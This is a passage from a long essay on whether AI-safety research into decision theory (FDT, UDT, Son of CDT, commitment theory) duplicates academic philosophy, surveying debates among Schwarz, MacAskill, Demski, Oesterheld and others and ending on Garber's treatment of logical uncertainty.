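Christiano's claim about the other axis is less secure. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a recent LessWrong post, also treats the relation between choices made before and after an observation as a separate question from what to suppose about each act and how to score a gamble. But any agent that acts more than once needs some answer to that question. An agent who has reached the city either pays the driver or keeps the money, and agreeing on the meaning of "rational" does not settle which she should do.

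### If nobody would build a CDT agent

The agreement between Shlegeris and Garfinkel can also count against funding more research, because if every camp would refuse to build a CDT agent, the practical question may already look settled. Garfinkel at first thought rival criteria mostly support the same advice to developers. He compared R_CDT with R_UDT, on which an act is rational only if it comes from the procedure that would produce the most value if followed over the agent's whole life. Both seemed to him to imply that developers should build AI systems that take one box even when both boxes are transparent.

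Even Schwarz, who defends two-boxing, calls it uncontroversial that an agent who can bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so.

However, people can agree not to build a CDT agent without agreeing on what to build instead. Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite its own code at 7 a.m. and expects to face Newcomb's problem many times. The predictors are all 99% accurate, but some examined the agent before 7 and others will examine it afterward. Let q be the probability that an earlier predictor has already filled the opaque box. The agent works out what each possible rewrite would cause.

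| Predictor examined the agent | If the new code one-boxes | If the new code two-boxes | What the agent writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 7 a.m. | $990,000 | $11,000 | One-box |
| Before 7 a.m. | q × $1,000,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | Two-box |

The later predictors will read the new code, so the rewrite causes them to fill the box. Nothing the agent does at 7 can change the earlier predictors' predictions, so one-boxing against them looks like giving up $1,000. The agent therefore writes code that one-boxes except against predictors who examined the agent before the rewrite. People in AI safety call the result "Son of CDT".

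Some readers on LessWrong could not see why even a CDT agent would want the exception. A good predictor who studied the old code at 6 a.m. could work out that the agent would add it, and would leave the box empty. An agent without the exception would probably have received the million. The reply was that a CDT agent can know the predictor foresaw the exception and still add it, because adding it does not cause the box to be empty. An agent that refrained because the predictor would have foreseen the change would no longer be following CDT.

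The rewritten agent's choice depends on what the rewrite causes rather than on timing. Suppose someone copied the agent at 6 a.m. and the copy now runs somewhere that news of the rewrite never reaches. If the two play a prisoner's dilemma at noon, the rewritten agent defects, because its new code had no effect on the copy. It cooperates with a copy made from the new code at 8 a.m., because a cooperative rewrite at 7 a.m. causes both to cooperate.

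Bensinger and Garfinkel disagreed about how far this goes. Bensinger imagined a voter who rewrote herself in this way at 20. He thought she would coordinate with friends whose thinking had come to resemble hers since then, but would ignore any resemblance that came from growing up together. Garfinkel doubted that she would take either resemblance into account, because changing only herself would not cause her friends to vote differently. Garfinkel seems to be right by the logic of CDT, except where her new way of thinking influences theirs.

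Son of CDT also remains vulnerable to blackmail by anyone who has its old code. In what Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, the blackmailer uses that code to predict whether the agent will pay. Rewriting the code can't change what the blackmailer has already read, so the rewritten agent still pays. FDT's supporters would build an agent that refuses to pay.

A developer is in much the same position as the agent at 7 a.m. If she judges designs by their causal effects, she will want an AI system that one-boxes against predictors who examine it later. She will have no reason to make it respond to predictions completed before she began, or to designs that other developers reached independently by similar reasoning. Garfinkel became less confident as the discussion went on that the decision theories would converge on the same designs. He still thought they would all favour systems that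 one-box and, for a developer building twins, twins that cooperate. But he allowed that the theories might differ on cooperation between agents with no causal contact.

Nobody has fully specified Son of CDT, and its content depends on the situations the original agent expects to face. An agent that expected large rewards for choosing options in alphabetical order might rewrite itself to choose that way. It is also unclear how much the difference matters. One participant in an online discussion, who shared MIRI's views on nearly everything else, put the chance that an aligned superintelligent CDT agent would turn out well above 99%, and asked for an argument to the contrary.

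Anthony DiGiovanni, who has also written about decision theory for AI, argues that people can't be confident that advanced AI systems will converge on a right answer, especially before those systems make high-stakes decisions. A system could do what its developers intend and still take risks they would reject, because its standards of rationality differ from theirs. He thinks developers may therefore have to align a system's decision theory as well as its goals, which is hard because people themselves disagree about decision theory.

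### Bensinger's reply

Bensinger rejected the division of labour. He argued that asking what makes a decision good in an AI is the same as asking what makes it good in a brain. A person and a pocket calculator add by different methods, but the rules of arithmetic are the same for both. In his view, a person designing an AI system, an AI system designing its successor and a person trying to improve her own reasoning are all working on versions of one task.

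He also denied that MIRI cares mainly about procedures. He pointed out that FDT is named "functional" when it could have been named "algorithmic". An FDT agent can cooperate with any agent that gives the same outputs for the relevant inputs, whatever steps it takes to reach them. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* supports his reading, since it presents the family of theories that includes FDT as "the principle of rational choice".

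Philosophers write procedures as well. When CDT gave no clear answer in Death in Damascus, James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius proposed step-by-step methods of deliberation that they thought captured CDT's appeal. Bensinger saw MIRI's algorithms as the same kind of work and placed them in the success-first tradition that Greene describes. He also thought the dispute could become practical for people. If someone learned to run a human mind on a computer, defenders of CDT could face exact copies of themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, and CDT would require them to defect.

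Garfinkel agreed that it makes no difference whether a decision is made in a brain or in a machine. He distinguished claims about what is rational from processes for making choices, and either can concern a person or a machine. He found R_UDT less plausible than R_CDT as a claim about rationality because R_UDT violates a principle he called "Don't Make Things Worse". If the boxes are transparent and the predictor errs 1% of the time, an agent committed to one-boxing will sometimes see that the box meant for the million is empty, but will still leave the $1,000 and get nothing.

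Bensinger compared an agent who takes only the empty box to a factory robot whose design works so well 99% of the time that its failures in the other 1% are worth accepting. In his view, people are tempted to take the $1,000 because they imagine they can step outside the process that produces their choices. An agent who changes her mind in front of the empty box never had the one-boxing policy. He asked what would make Garfinkel's principle correct if following it leaves people with less of everything else they value.

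R_CDT breaks a different principle, that a criterion should not be self-effacing, and no criterion can satisfy both. Garfinkel would give up the principle against self-effacing criteria, but he offered this as an intuition and thought there was little further argument to make. Another participant wondered whether there might be no perfect criterion, much as Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system meets every reasonable condition. In *Realism and rationality*, Garfinkel (2019) had considered the more general possibility that there are no objective facts about what anyone should do. If there are none, he suggested, people in the safety community who discuss which decision theory is correct may resemble an atheist who joins enthusiastically in theological debates.

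Garfinkel's distinction is sound, but it doesn't divide the two communities as neatly as he first suggested. Bensinger's reply therefore lends some support to the redundancy view. If MIRI is also looking for a criterion, it is working on a question that philosophers have studied for decades, and its defenders have to show that its answers are better or that philosophers neglected part of the question.

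### What the research is for

Shlegeris asked what to write into an agent, but Bensinger gave a different reason for the research. CDT and EDT give strange and inconsistent advice, which he took as a sign that people misunderstand something basic about how decision-making works. He thought that clearing up this confusion should help researchers understand optimisation and intelligence in general. He said the main reason had never been a fear that someone would mistakenly build CDT into an AI system. He did not mind if an AI system came to reason correctly without anyone programming a decision theory into it, so long as its builders could still see the properties that matter for safety.

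Wei Dai's aims are similar. He hopes to understand how flawed decision-making in AI systems could cause failures, to make progress on related puzzles, and to put human rationality on firmer foundations. He does not expect to give developers a specification, or a proof that their system has no decision-theoretic flaws. When a reader objected that such a proof seemed important, Dai replied that nobody has a formal definition of a flaw, and that any definition might itself be flawed.

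Dai would rather understand how people solve philosophical problems, so that an AI system could continue the work. He compared this to factoring a large number, where looking for a good algorithm is easier than looking for the factors by hand. Mistakes about method may also do less harm. Dai doubts that people's current ways of making decisions are close enough to the correct decision theory for ordinary reflection to lead them there, but he thinks their ways of doing philosophy are plausibly close enough to the right ones to be self-correcting.

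On these accounts, most of the work remains even after researchers agree not to build a CDT agent. But the accounts also make the benefits of that work hard to measure. Another reader pointed out that several of Dai's purposes would justify many other kinds of research, and Dai answered that he had not meant to rank decision theory above the alternatives. He thought it was more tractable than some, such as working out which physical systems have good or bad experiences, because a decision theory has to solve so many problems at once that real progress is easy to recognise. He conceded that the lack of clear recent progress could count against the field.

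### "Commitment theory"

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied recently proposed giving the two projects different names. Schmied suggests that updateless theorists could stop claiming that the acts they recommend are rational. Decision theory would remain the study of which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" would be the study of how agents should bind their future selves to act otherwise.

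Schmied begins with a case of blackmail in which a near-perfect predictor of people's behaviour knows someone's embarrassing secret and demands $100. Making the threat is slightly bad for the blackmailer, so he makes it only if he expects payment. Everyone agrees that a person who could commit in advance to refusing should do so. Schmied then generalises to a "great commitment", in which a person resolves now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He thinks a person can make this resolution simply by taking it to heart, much as someone can resolve at night to get up early. A person who has made it then pays Parfit's driver out of loyalty to her past self, and she doesn't have to believe that paying is rational.

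Schmied tests the idea on a version of a case that MacAskill devised against FDT. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases has left two boxes. The right-hand box will cover the agent's living room in glitter and cost her a few hours of cleaning. The left-hand box is empty unless the predictor expected her to choose the right-hand box on seeing a bomb in the left, in which case there is a bomb in it. She looks and sees the bomb. Let D stand for how bad it is to burn to death, C for how bad the cleaning is, and ε for the predictor's error rate. Judged in advance, the policies for this situation have these expected costs:

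- take the left-hand box even on seeing a bomb: ε × D
- take the right-hand box on seeing a bomb: (1 − ε) × C

If burning to death is less than about a trillion trillion times as bad as the cleaning, taking the left-hand box is the better policy, and FDT recommends it even to an agent who can see the bomb. Under Schmied's proposal, the agent can call the choice irrational and make it anyway. He admits that whether a real person could keep such a commitment is an empirical question, and several of his readers said they would not.

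Dai objected to giving up the word "rational" without first ruling out a more elegant theory, on which an agent should simply do what is rational at all times. He also worried that a compromise adopted to win people over would leave them more confused later. Schmied replied that he meant the compromise mainly as a way to start conversations, and that one could treat decision and commitment as two parts of rationality. He doesn't hold the view himself. *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the series the post belongs to, starts from commitment theory and argues that updateless theories need substantial metaphysical assumptions and that those assumptions are true.

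The philosopher Kenny Easwaran was more sympathetic. He thinks CDT and FDT are both right, because CDT identifies the rational act and FDT the rational algorithm. In his view, Newcomb's problem shows that the rational algorithm need not produce the rational act. He said he had been hinting at this in his papers, most recently *Tickles, iteration, and habits* (Easwaran, Levinstein and Shear, 2026). Yudkowsky called this a misunderstanding. He replied that an FDT agent's algorithm is fixed and she is working out what it will output, not asking what would happen if she had a different one.

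Yudkowsky also pointed out that a CDT agent who makes the great commitment becomes Son of CDT rather than an FDT agent. Schmied answered that this hardly matters for humans, because nobody was predicting them accurately enough before they made the commitment. That answer is weaker for an AI system, since anyone who kept an old copy of its code could use the copy to make such predictions.

Schmied acknowledges that philosophers already discuss such commitments under the heading of binding, so a new name would not make the subject new to them. He names Meacham's cohesive theory as the academic theory closest to FDT. One of his readers suggested that the old academic dispute between causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT) might matter more than the newer one about updateless commitment. An AI system that makes its commitments on evidential grounds might try to cooperate with distant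 civilisations that it can never contact, because its own choice is evidence about theirs. A system that makes them on causal grounds would not.

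## The case that the two fields need each other

Under Schmied's proposal, philosophers and safety researchers could work separately on different subjects. Those who think the two groups need each other expect both to do worse if they work separately. They reject premise 3 of the redundancy argument, that philosophers' results are available to AI developers, because someone usually has to correct or extend a result from one field before the other can use it. Their evidence comes from philosophers' close readings of safety researchers' papers and from papers the two groups wrote together.

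### What a referee found wrong with FDT

In 2018 Schwarz published *On Functional Decision Theory*, which includes much of his referee report for a philosophy journal on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He had advised the editors to accept a resubmission with major revisions, but they rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after one round of revisions. Schwarz found this understandable, since highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. He denied that the editors had rejected the paper because Yudkowsky and Soares were outsiders, and mainly blamed a presentation that was less clear and accurate than it could have been.

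He agreed that Yudkowsky and Soares had a significant point but thought they had not placed it properly in the existing literature. They had not mentioned Gauthier or Fisher, although FDT closely resembles both of their theories. They had taken their picture of CDT from Pearl and ignored almost all of the more detailed versions, such as those of Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms. They had also faulted EDT over simple medical examples without answering Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, who defend EDT by arguing that the relevant decisions would have to be highly unusual.

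Schwarz's most useful criticism was that the theory is ambiguous. In some passages an FDT agent asks what would happen if she took one box, and in others what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. Blackmail shows why the first question can't be the right one. Someone who never pays is less likely to receive a threat, and FDT counts this in favour of refusing. But she can only refuse a threat she has received, so avoiding the threat can't be part of what would happen if she refused. Schwarz recommended using the second question throughout, even though it requires the agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood and he knew of no good model for doing that.

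Schwarz also doubted that FDT agents do better than others. In a case he calls Procreation, someone knows that having a child would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having the child, while a CDT agent with the same father stays childless and has a much better life. FDT's defenders reply that the comparison is unfair, because a CDT agent whose father also followed CDT would probably never have been born. Schwarz preferred to compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them. He admitted that he couldn't prove his test was better.

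Schwarz then offered developers another way to get the behaviour that makes FDT attractive, which is to change what the agent cares about. Suppose the police arrest two clones. Each gets 5 years in prison if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. A selfish CDT agent confesses. If she minds her clone's years as much as her own, she looks at the total:

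| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| She stays silent | 2 years | 10 years |
| She confesses | 10 years | 10 years |

Silence is now never worse and sometimes much better, so a CDT agent can choose it. Likewise, someone too proud to give in will refuse to pay a blackmailer. If Schwarz wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that situation practically never arises.

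Defenders of FDT object that this swaps the problem for an easier one. That objection is fair if the question is which theory of rationality is correct, but a developer can make the swap because she influences both an AI system's values and how it chooses. However, values affect a system's behavior in every situation. Few people would want to build a vengeful machine, for example, even though it would be hard to blackmail.

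### The bomb and the calculators

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) raised several further objections. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, had suggested writing the critique as a quick way to understand why philosophers and the LessWrong community disagreed. Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, commented on a draft section by section and later posted those comments under the published version, along with a short general reply.

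MacAskill's best-known objection is Bomb, which Schmied later adapted. In both versions, a predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases has put a bomb in the left box because she expected the agent to take the right one. In MacAskill's, taking the right box costs $100. The predictor is long dead but left a note explaining what she did, and the agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict the agent's choices again. Under CDT and EDT, the agent should pay the $100, but under FDT she should take the box with the bomb, because if her algorithm output "left", the predictor's simulation of her would have done so too, and the left box would be empty.

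MacAskill thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle he believes any plausible decision theory should satisfy. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of her situation and the outcome of each act should choose the act that brings her the most utility.

Demski replied that the agent is like a gambler who takes a bet at excellent odds, loses, and then complains that the bet looks foolish. By the same calculation as in Schmied's version, taking the left box is the better policy in advance unless avoiding the fire is worth more than $100 trillion trillion. He also argued that any statement of a decision problem should specify how agents enter it, and that theories should be judged on how agents do across the whole setup.

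Under Guaranteed Payoffs, Parfit's hitchhiker should also keep her $1,000 once she is safe in the city. Anyone who thinks she should pay has already rejected the principle, and Bomb only increases what the agent loses by doing so. MacAskill can still say that she should have become the sort of person who pays. He prefers a "global" version of CDT, which assesses acts, characters and rules by their effects.

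Another of MacAskill's readers found a version of Bomb that does count against UDT, at least for people. Suppose the predictor also shows a bomb to its simulation of the agent. An agent who sees a bomb then can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she cares only about herself, she should take the right box, because taking the left one will kill her if she is real, and her choice won't matter to her if she is the simulation. UDT can't recommend this because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is her. This is the problem of indexical values on Dai's list. The reader thought it mattered less for AI, since a developer has little reason to give a machine selfish values.

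MacAskill's second major objection is that nothing settles which algorithm a physical process is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two machines compute different functions if the sign means the same thing in both places, but the same function if its meaning is reversed abroad. On MacAskill's view, which function the foreign calculator computes depends on how we choose to interpret it. But FDT tells an agent to take one box if the predictor ran her algorithm, so her choice would depend on an arbitrary interpretation of the predictor's machinery. The problem is worse because most theories of computation allow one physical process to run a great many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, she would have to imagine the economy changing along with her decision.

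Demski agreed that a successful theory must not have that consequence and called this one of the main obstacles. But he argued that other theories need the same missing account. For example, people who believe that suffering depends on which computations a brain performs also need facts about what a physical system computes. He added that an agent's views about such dependence might be subjective, as her probabilities are. These replies answer the charge that FDT is uniquely obscure, but they don't help a developer who needs to know what her system will treat as a copy of itself.

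A related objection is that real predictors may not run anything like the agent's algorithm. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. FDT seems to recommend two-boxing against such a predictor, and MacAskill thinks most realistic versions of Newcomb's problem are like this. Demski was sympathetic and suggested that FDT's supporters might not want to one-box against such weak methods. MacAskill thought that giving up one-boxing in these cases would remove much of the reason for the theory, since the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes its prediction.

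The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding. MacAskill had objected that if only an agent's earlier probabilities count, someone who once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches must order avocado even after learning that she prefers hummus. Demski explained that an updateless agent chooses a response to each thing she might learn, and the best such policy is to order whatever she turns out to like. Demski granted that Yudkowsky and Soares had "dropped the ball" by not defining the problems on which FDT is supposed to do best. He thought they could have used a standard game-theory model that represents a problem as a tree of choices and chance events and makes clear which plan UDT recommends.

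MacAskill thinks the best procedure to code into an AI system will be far messier than CDT, EDT or FDT, and will depend on the system's computing resources and the world it will face. That is awkward for anyone who hopes to give developers a theory.

### FDT in a philosophy journal

While that argument continued, FDT did reach a leading philosophy journal, the *Journal of Philosophy*, which published the final version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020). Soares and Levinstein (2017) had presented an earlier version at a workshop in Seattle, when MIRI's *New paper* (2017) described FDT as the institute's own proposal for a general-purpose decision theory. The published abstract drops the word "fatal" from the 2017 abstract's claim that CDT and EDT "both face fatal counterexamples".

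The joint paper has much of what Schwarz found lacking in the other paper. Levinstein and Soares credit Gauthier, Meacham and Spohn with related ideas and discuss Joyce's and Arntzenius's versions of CDT in detail. They state plainly that an FDT agent intervenes on her algorithm, not her act. They accept that she should take both boxes if the predictor goes only by eye colour, and admit that the theory still needs an account of when two algorithms are similar.

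Some of Levinstein and Soares's cases build on philosophers' work. One is a version of Ahmed's Dicing with Death, in which a merchant offers the traveller in Damascus a truly random coin for $1. She values her life at $1,000. Death can predict whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land. If she doesn't buy it, he will certainly find her. If she does, she has an even chance of surviving, so the coin is worth $499 to her after its price. But a CDT agent assigns some probability to Death being in Damascus, and whatever that probability is, at least one of staying and fleeing has an expected value of $500 or more. She therefore declines the coin, and Death finds her. Levinstein and Soares find it hard to believe that even committed causal theorists would do this, but Schwarz had already written that most causal theorists would not agree that CDT gets Ahmed's case wrong.

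In another case, the traveller may also climb Mount Olympus for $1,001. If she dies there, she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. Escaping Death is worth $1,000.

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Climbing is worse than either alternative in every column, so every standard version of CDT rules it out, and the CDT agent dies in one of the cities with nothing. The FDT agent expects Death to be wherever she goes, so she climbs and gets $500. An EDT agent climbs too. Causal theorists who already accept that two-boxers end up with less money can accept this result for the same reason, so the case probably won't persuade many of them.

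### A bet that CDT agents lose

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), published in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, describes a losing bet that a causal decision theorist would pay to enter even though she could decline it. A causal theorist can say that a two-boxer did the best she could with what was in the boxes, but it is harder to say this of someone who takes that bet.

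A seller offers two boxes for $1 each. A buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys therefore has a 25% chance of holding $3, and he loses 25 cents on average:

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

An EDT agent sees this and buys nothing. A CDT agent reasons from the probabilities he has before he chooses. Let p₁ be the probability that the seller predicted he would buy the first box, p₂ the second box, and p₀ neither. Then:

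- the probability of money in the first box is p₀ + p₂
- the probability of money in the second box is p₀ + p₁

These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, because p₀, p₁ and p₂ sum to 1. At least one box therefore has a probability of one half or more of containing $3. The CDT agent expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from buying that box, so he buys it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turned the average loss into a certain one. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows he will buy a box on Tuesday if he gets the chance, and on Monday he treats that purchase like any other future event. He expects to lose 25 cents on it, so he pays the 20 cents, even though he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

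The seller needs little skill at prediction. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The CDT agent then values one of them at 5 cents or more above its price, so he buys it and loses 5.5 cents on average.

The buyer's obvious defence is to toss a coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a seller who can see him do so could empty both boxes, and a CDT agent would then stop tossing coins. Their stronger reply is that if the buyer is a deterministic program, a seller who has its source code can predict it perfectly. A causal theorist who insists that true CDT agents are unpredictable would have to say that no such program can follow CDT.

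In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz answered that they had attacked a version of CDT he doesn't hold. On his version, an act must still look best at the moment of choice, after the buyer has taken his own intentions into account. Neither box passes that test, so the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, he makes 50 cents on average and does better than an EDT agent. If she can foresee it, no option is stable, and Schwarz could understand someone who said that the norms of rationality don't settle what to do. A philosopher can stop there, but a developer still needs an answer, because her program will do something and other people may have its code, which could let them predict what it does.

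This is good evidence that safety researchers' interest in programs can sharpen an old dispute, but weaker evidence that philosophers needed their help. In *Frustration and Delay*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed describes a case in which a CDT agent declines a free $1,000 and foreseeably ends up $1,000 poorer. Schwarz was more troubled by a case from another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, in which a CDT agent pays $60 to exchange whichever of three boxes she has just chosen. Stuart Armstrong had posted a scenario on LessWrong that was almost identical to Oesterheld and Conitzer's. Their bet doesn't favour FDT over its older rivals, since EDT and Spohn's theory also rule out buying a box.

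### Acting without knowing which theory is right

*The Evidentialist's Wager*, another collaboration, considers what to do while the dispute continues. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues imagine a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease and the opaque box holds ten doses or none. Taking both boxes saves one more life by CDT's standard, while taking only the opaque box saves about nine more by EDT's standard if the predictor is reliable.

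"The Evidentialist's Wager" argues that someone who is unsure which decision theory is right should hedge, taking into account how much is at stake under each one. It adds that the universe is probably very large and contains many similar agents facing similar choices. Under EDT, her choice is evidence about all of theirs, so the stakes grow with their number. Under CDT, the stakes stay at one life, because she has no effect on the others. Suppose she has 99% confidence in CDT and 1% in EDT, the predictor is perfect, and n agents, including her, will all choose alike. The stakes under EDT are then 9n lives. If she multiplies each theory's stakes by her confidence in it, she should take one box when 0.01 × 9n is greater than 0.99, which means when there are at least twelve agents.

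The argument works only for altruists, and only if there is a common scale for comparing the theories' stakes. MacAskill and colleagues propose such a scale, and they defend hedging with the example of a $5 book from the year 10,000 that explains which decision theory is correct. With ten lives at stake, it would seem reckless not to buy the book, but neither theory supports buying it, since each already recommends a choice. Although MacAskill is one of FDT's sternest critics, he and his colleagues point out that their wager also often supports acting on FDT when an altruist is torn between FDT and CDT.

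### Whether academics now discuss FDT

Some academic philosophers discuss decision theories from AI-safety research, although many of the links between the fields involve Levinstein. Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024) mentions FDT alongside Meacham's cohesive theory as a rival to EDT that gives the same answer in Newcomb's problem. It concludes that Newcomb's problem can't be what shows EDT to be flawed. Levinstein is also a co-author of Easwaran's 2026 paper about habits.

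Other academics have no obvious tie to MIRI. One is Kocurek, who favours CDT but tries to repair FDT's largest gap in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. Few people, he notes, know which algorithm they use. Such a person can suppose that her algorithm, whatever it is, recommends one-boxing without supposing anything impossible. Schwarz had made a similar suggestion. Only an agent who is certain which function she runs has to imagine that function giving an output it does not give. Kocurek thinks this certainty is rare among people but may be common among artificial agents with access to their own source code. The problem is therefore smaller for philosophers but remains for people who build AI systems, though Kocurek also argues that it can be solved.

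Arvid Sjölander, a statistician at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, criticises Levinstein and Soares in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) for saying that EDT gets Newcomb's problem right without defining what it means for a theory to do well. Schwarz and MacAskill had objected to the FDT paper on similar grounds. Sjölander scores a theory by the average payoff if a policy-maker could make a whole population follow it. His diagram includes a variable for the agent's decision theory, which he compares to the algorithm variable in FDT. With the usual sums of money, EDT beats CDT if moving people from CDT to EDT makes the predictor more than 0.1 percentage points less likely to expect two-boxing. He does not compare FDT by name, but on his assumptions any theory that always one-boxes scores the same as EDT.

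Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, still presents the dispute as one between CDT and EDT. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), he argues that CDT is right whenever the predictor relies on ordinary statistical patterns. He thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. The participant then couldn't tell whether she was the simulation, whose choice causes the prediction, so CDT itself would recommend taking one box. MacAskill's reader had used the same uncertainty to argue for taking the right-hand box in Bomb.

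FDT has therefore become a position that academics can cite, borrow from and try to repair, but it has not replaced the older choice between CDT and EDT. Philosophy journals have also begun to cover AI. *Editorial to “Decision theory and the future of AI”*, by Liu, Hartmann and Price, introduced an issue of *Synthese* on that theme. Price had earlier defended EDT with Ahmed.

### Telling academic work from safety work

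These collaborations make it hard to count how much decision theory each field produces.

| Paper | Where the authors worked | Journal | Connection to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levinstein and Soares | Universities and MIRI | *Journal of Philosophy* | MIRI called FDT its own proposal |
| Oesterheld and Conitzer | Duke University | *Philosophical Quarterly* | They discuss predictable AI agents, but the US National Science Foundation supported the work |
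| MacAskill and colleagues | Oxford, Duke, the Technical University of Berlin and the Forethought Foundation | *Journal of Philosophy* | The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies the worst risks from AI, lists it as research |

Some of the work in these three papers exists because people were worried about AI. Someone who sorts papers by journal will count all three as academic and may conclude that universities are already doing the work, but that count can't show that AI-safety research on decision theory is redundant. Crediting all three to AI safety would also be a mistake, since public science money supported at least one of them and each had at least one author on a university salary.

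A funder would do better to ask who paid for each paper and what its authors would have written otherwise. Levinstein might have written about Death in Damascus without Soares, but he probably wouldn't have defended MIRI's theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer's bet is harder to judge, because philosophers were publishing similar bets at about the same time.

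## Uncertainty about mathematics: what philosophers had and what was added

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about mathematical or logical facts that one has not worked out, even though they follow from what one knows. Philosophers and statisticians have been writing about it since at least 1950, though one might expect philosophers to have neglected it because most theories of rational belief assume that nobody has any.

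Someone who has not computed the 10^100th digit of pi, and has no reason to favour any of the ten possibilities, would naturally give a probability of 1/10 to the claim that it is a 7. This violates the axioms of probability, which require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is in fact a 7, the claim is a mathematical truth, so everything implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. She must then be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the same reasoning applies to the opposite claim, so the original claim must have a probability of 0. The axioms therefore require logical omniscience, which is certainty about every logical truth, however long it would take to work out.

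*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper from MIRI, distinguishes uncertainty about mathematics from ordinary ignorance. Someone who knows what program a computer runs may still be unsure of its output because she didn't see the coin toss that set its input. Or she may be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, and she hasn't done the calculation. She has to look at the coin to learn how it landed, but she can find the digit just by thinking for longer.

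An agent that is a program, like the AI in Dai's first UDT post, has this kind of ignorance about its own choice until it finishes calculating.

### What philosophers had by 2004

The usual defence of the axioms is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that she is certain to lose. Suppose the digit is a 7, and for 10 cents she sells a ticket that pays $1 if it is. She is certain to lose 90 cents, because the digit could not have been anything else. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this standard is implausibly strong, because a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against her just by knowing one logical fact that she doesn't. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the underlying problem in 1950, and in 1967 another statistician, Leonard Savage, asked for an extension of probability theory that would account for the time and effort that thinking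 takes.

Ian Hacking proposed a solution in the same year. On his more realistic account of personal probability, a person has to be certain of a logical truth only if she knows that it is one. A set of bets counts against her only if she loses in every situation she has not ruled out. She can therefore give the digit a probability of 1/10 until she works it out.

Garber developed this approach in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) to answer a puzzle from the philosopher Clark Glymour. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. On the standard Bayesian account, evidence e supports a hypothesis h if P(h ∣ e) is greater than P(h). But Einstein was already certain of the oddity, so for him the two probabilities were equal,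 and the account seems to imply that old evidence can never support a new theory.

Garber replied that Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered that his theory entailed Mercury's orbit. A logically omniscient physicist could never make such a discovery, because he would see all the consequences of a theory as soon as he thought of it. Garber concluded that philosophers could no longer treat logical omniscience as a harmless simplification. He also thought it absurd to call someone irrational for not knowing the first prime number above a million while excusing them for not knowing how many books the Library of Congress holds.

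His solution was to stop looking for one language that could express every scientific claim. He compared his alternative to a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the claims that matter to the problem in front of her. One of these can be "h entails e", which she enters as a single unit with no internal structure. As far as the calculator is concerned, this unit could be true or false, so she can give it any probability without accepting a Dutch book. Garber added one condition to make such units behave like entailment:

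P(A & B & "A entails B") = P(A & "A entails B")

In other words, she gives no probability to the case in which A is true and entails B but B is false. Garber proved that she can meet this condition while giving every claim of the form "A entails B" a probability strictly between 0 and 1, except when A is a tautology and B a contradiction.

For example, suppose a physicist gives h a probability of 0.2. She thinks there is a 60% chance that h entails e if h is true, and a 20% chance if h is false. When she proves the entailment, her probability for h becomes

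(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.43

Her confidence has more than doubled, although she has observed nothing new. But Garber's condition also allows starting figures that would have lowered her confidence. It would even allow her to assign a probability of 0.9 to the digit being a 7. Garber had shown that logical uncertainty can be coherent, but not which probabilities are reasonable.

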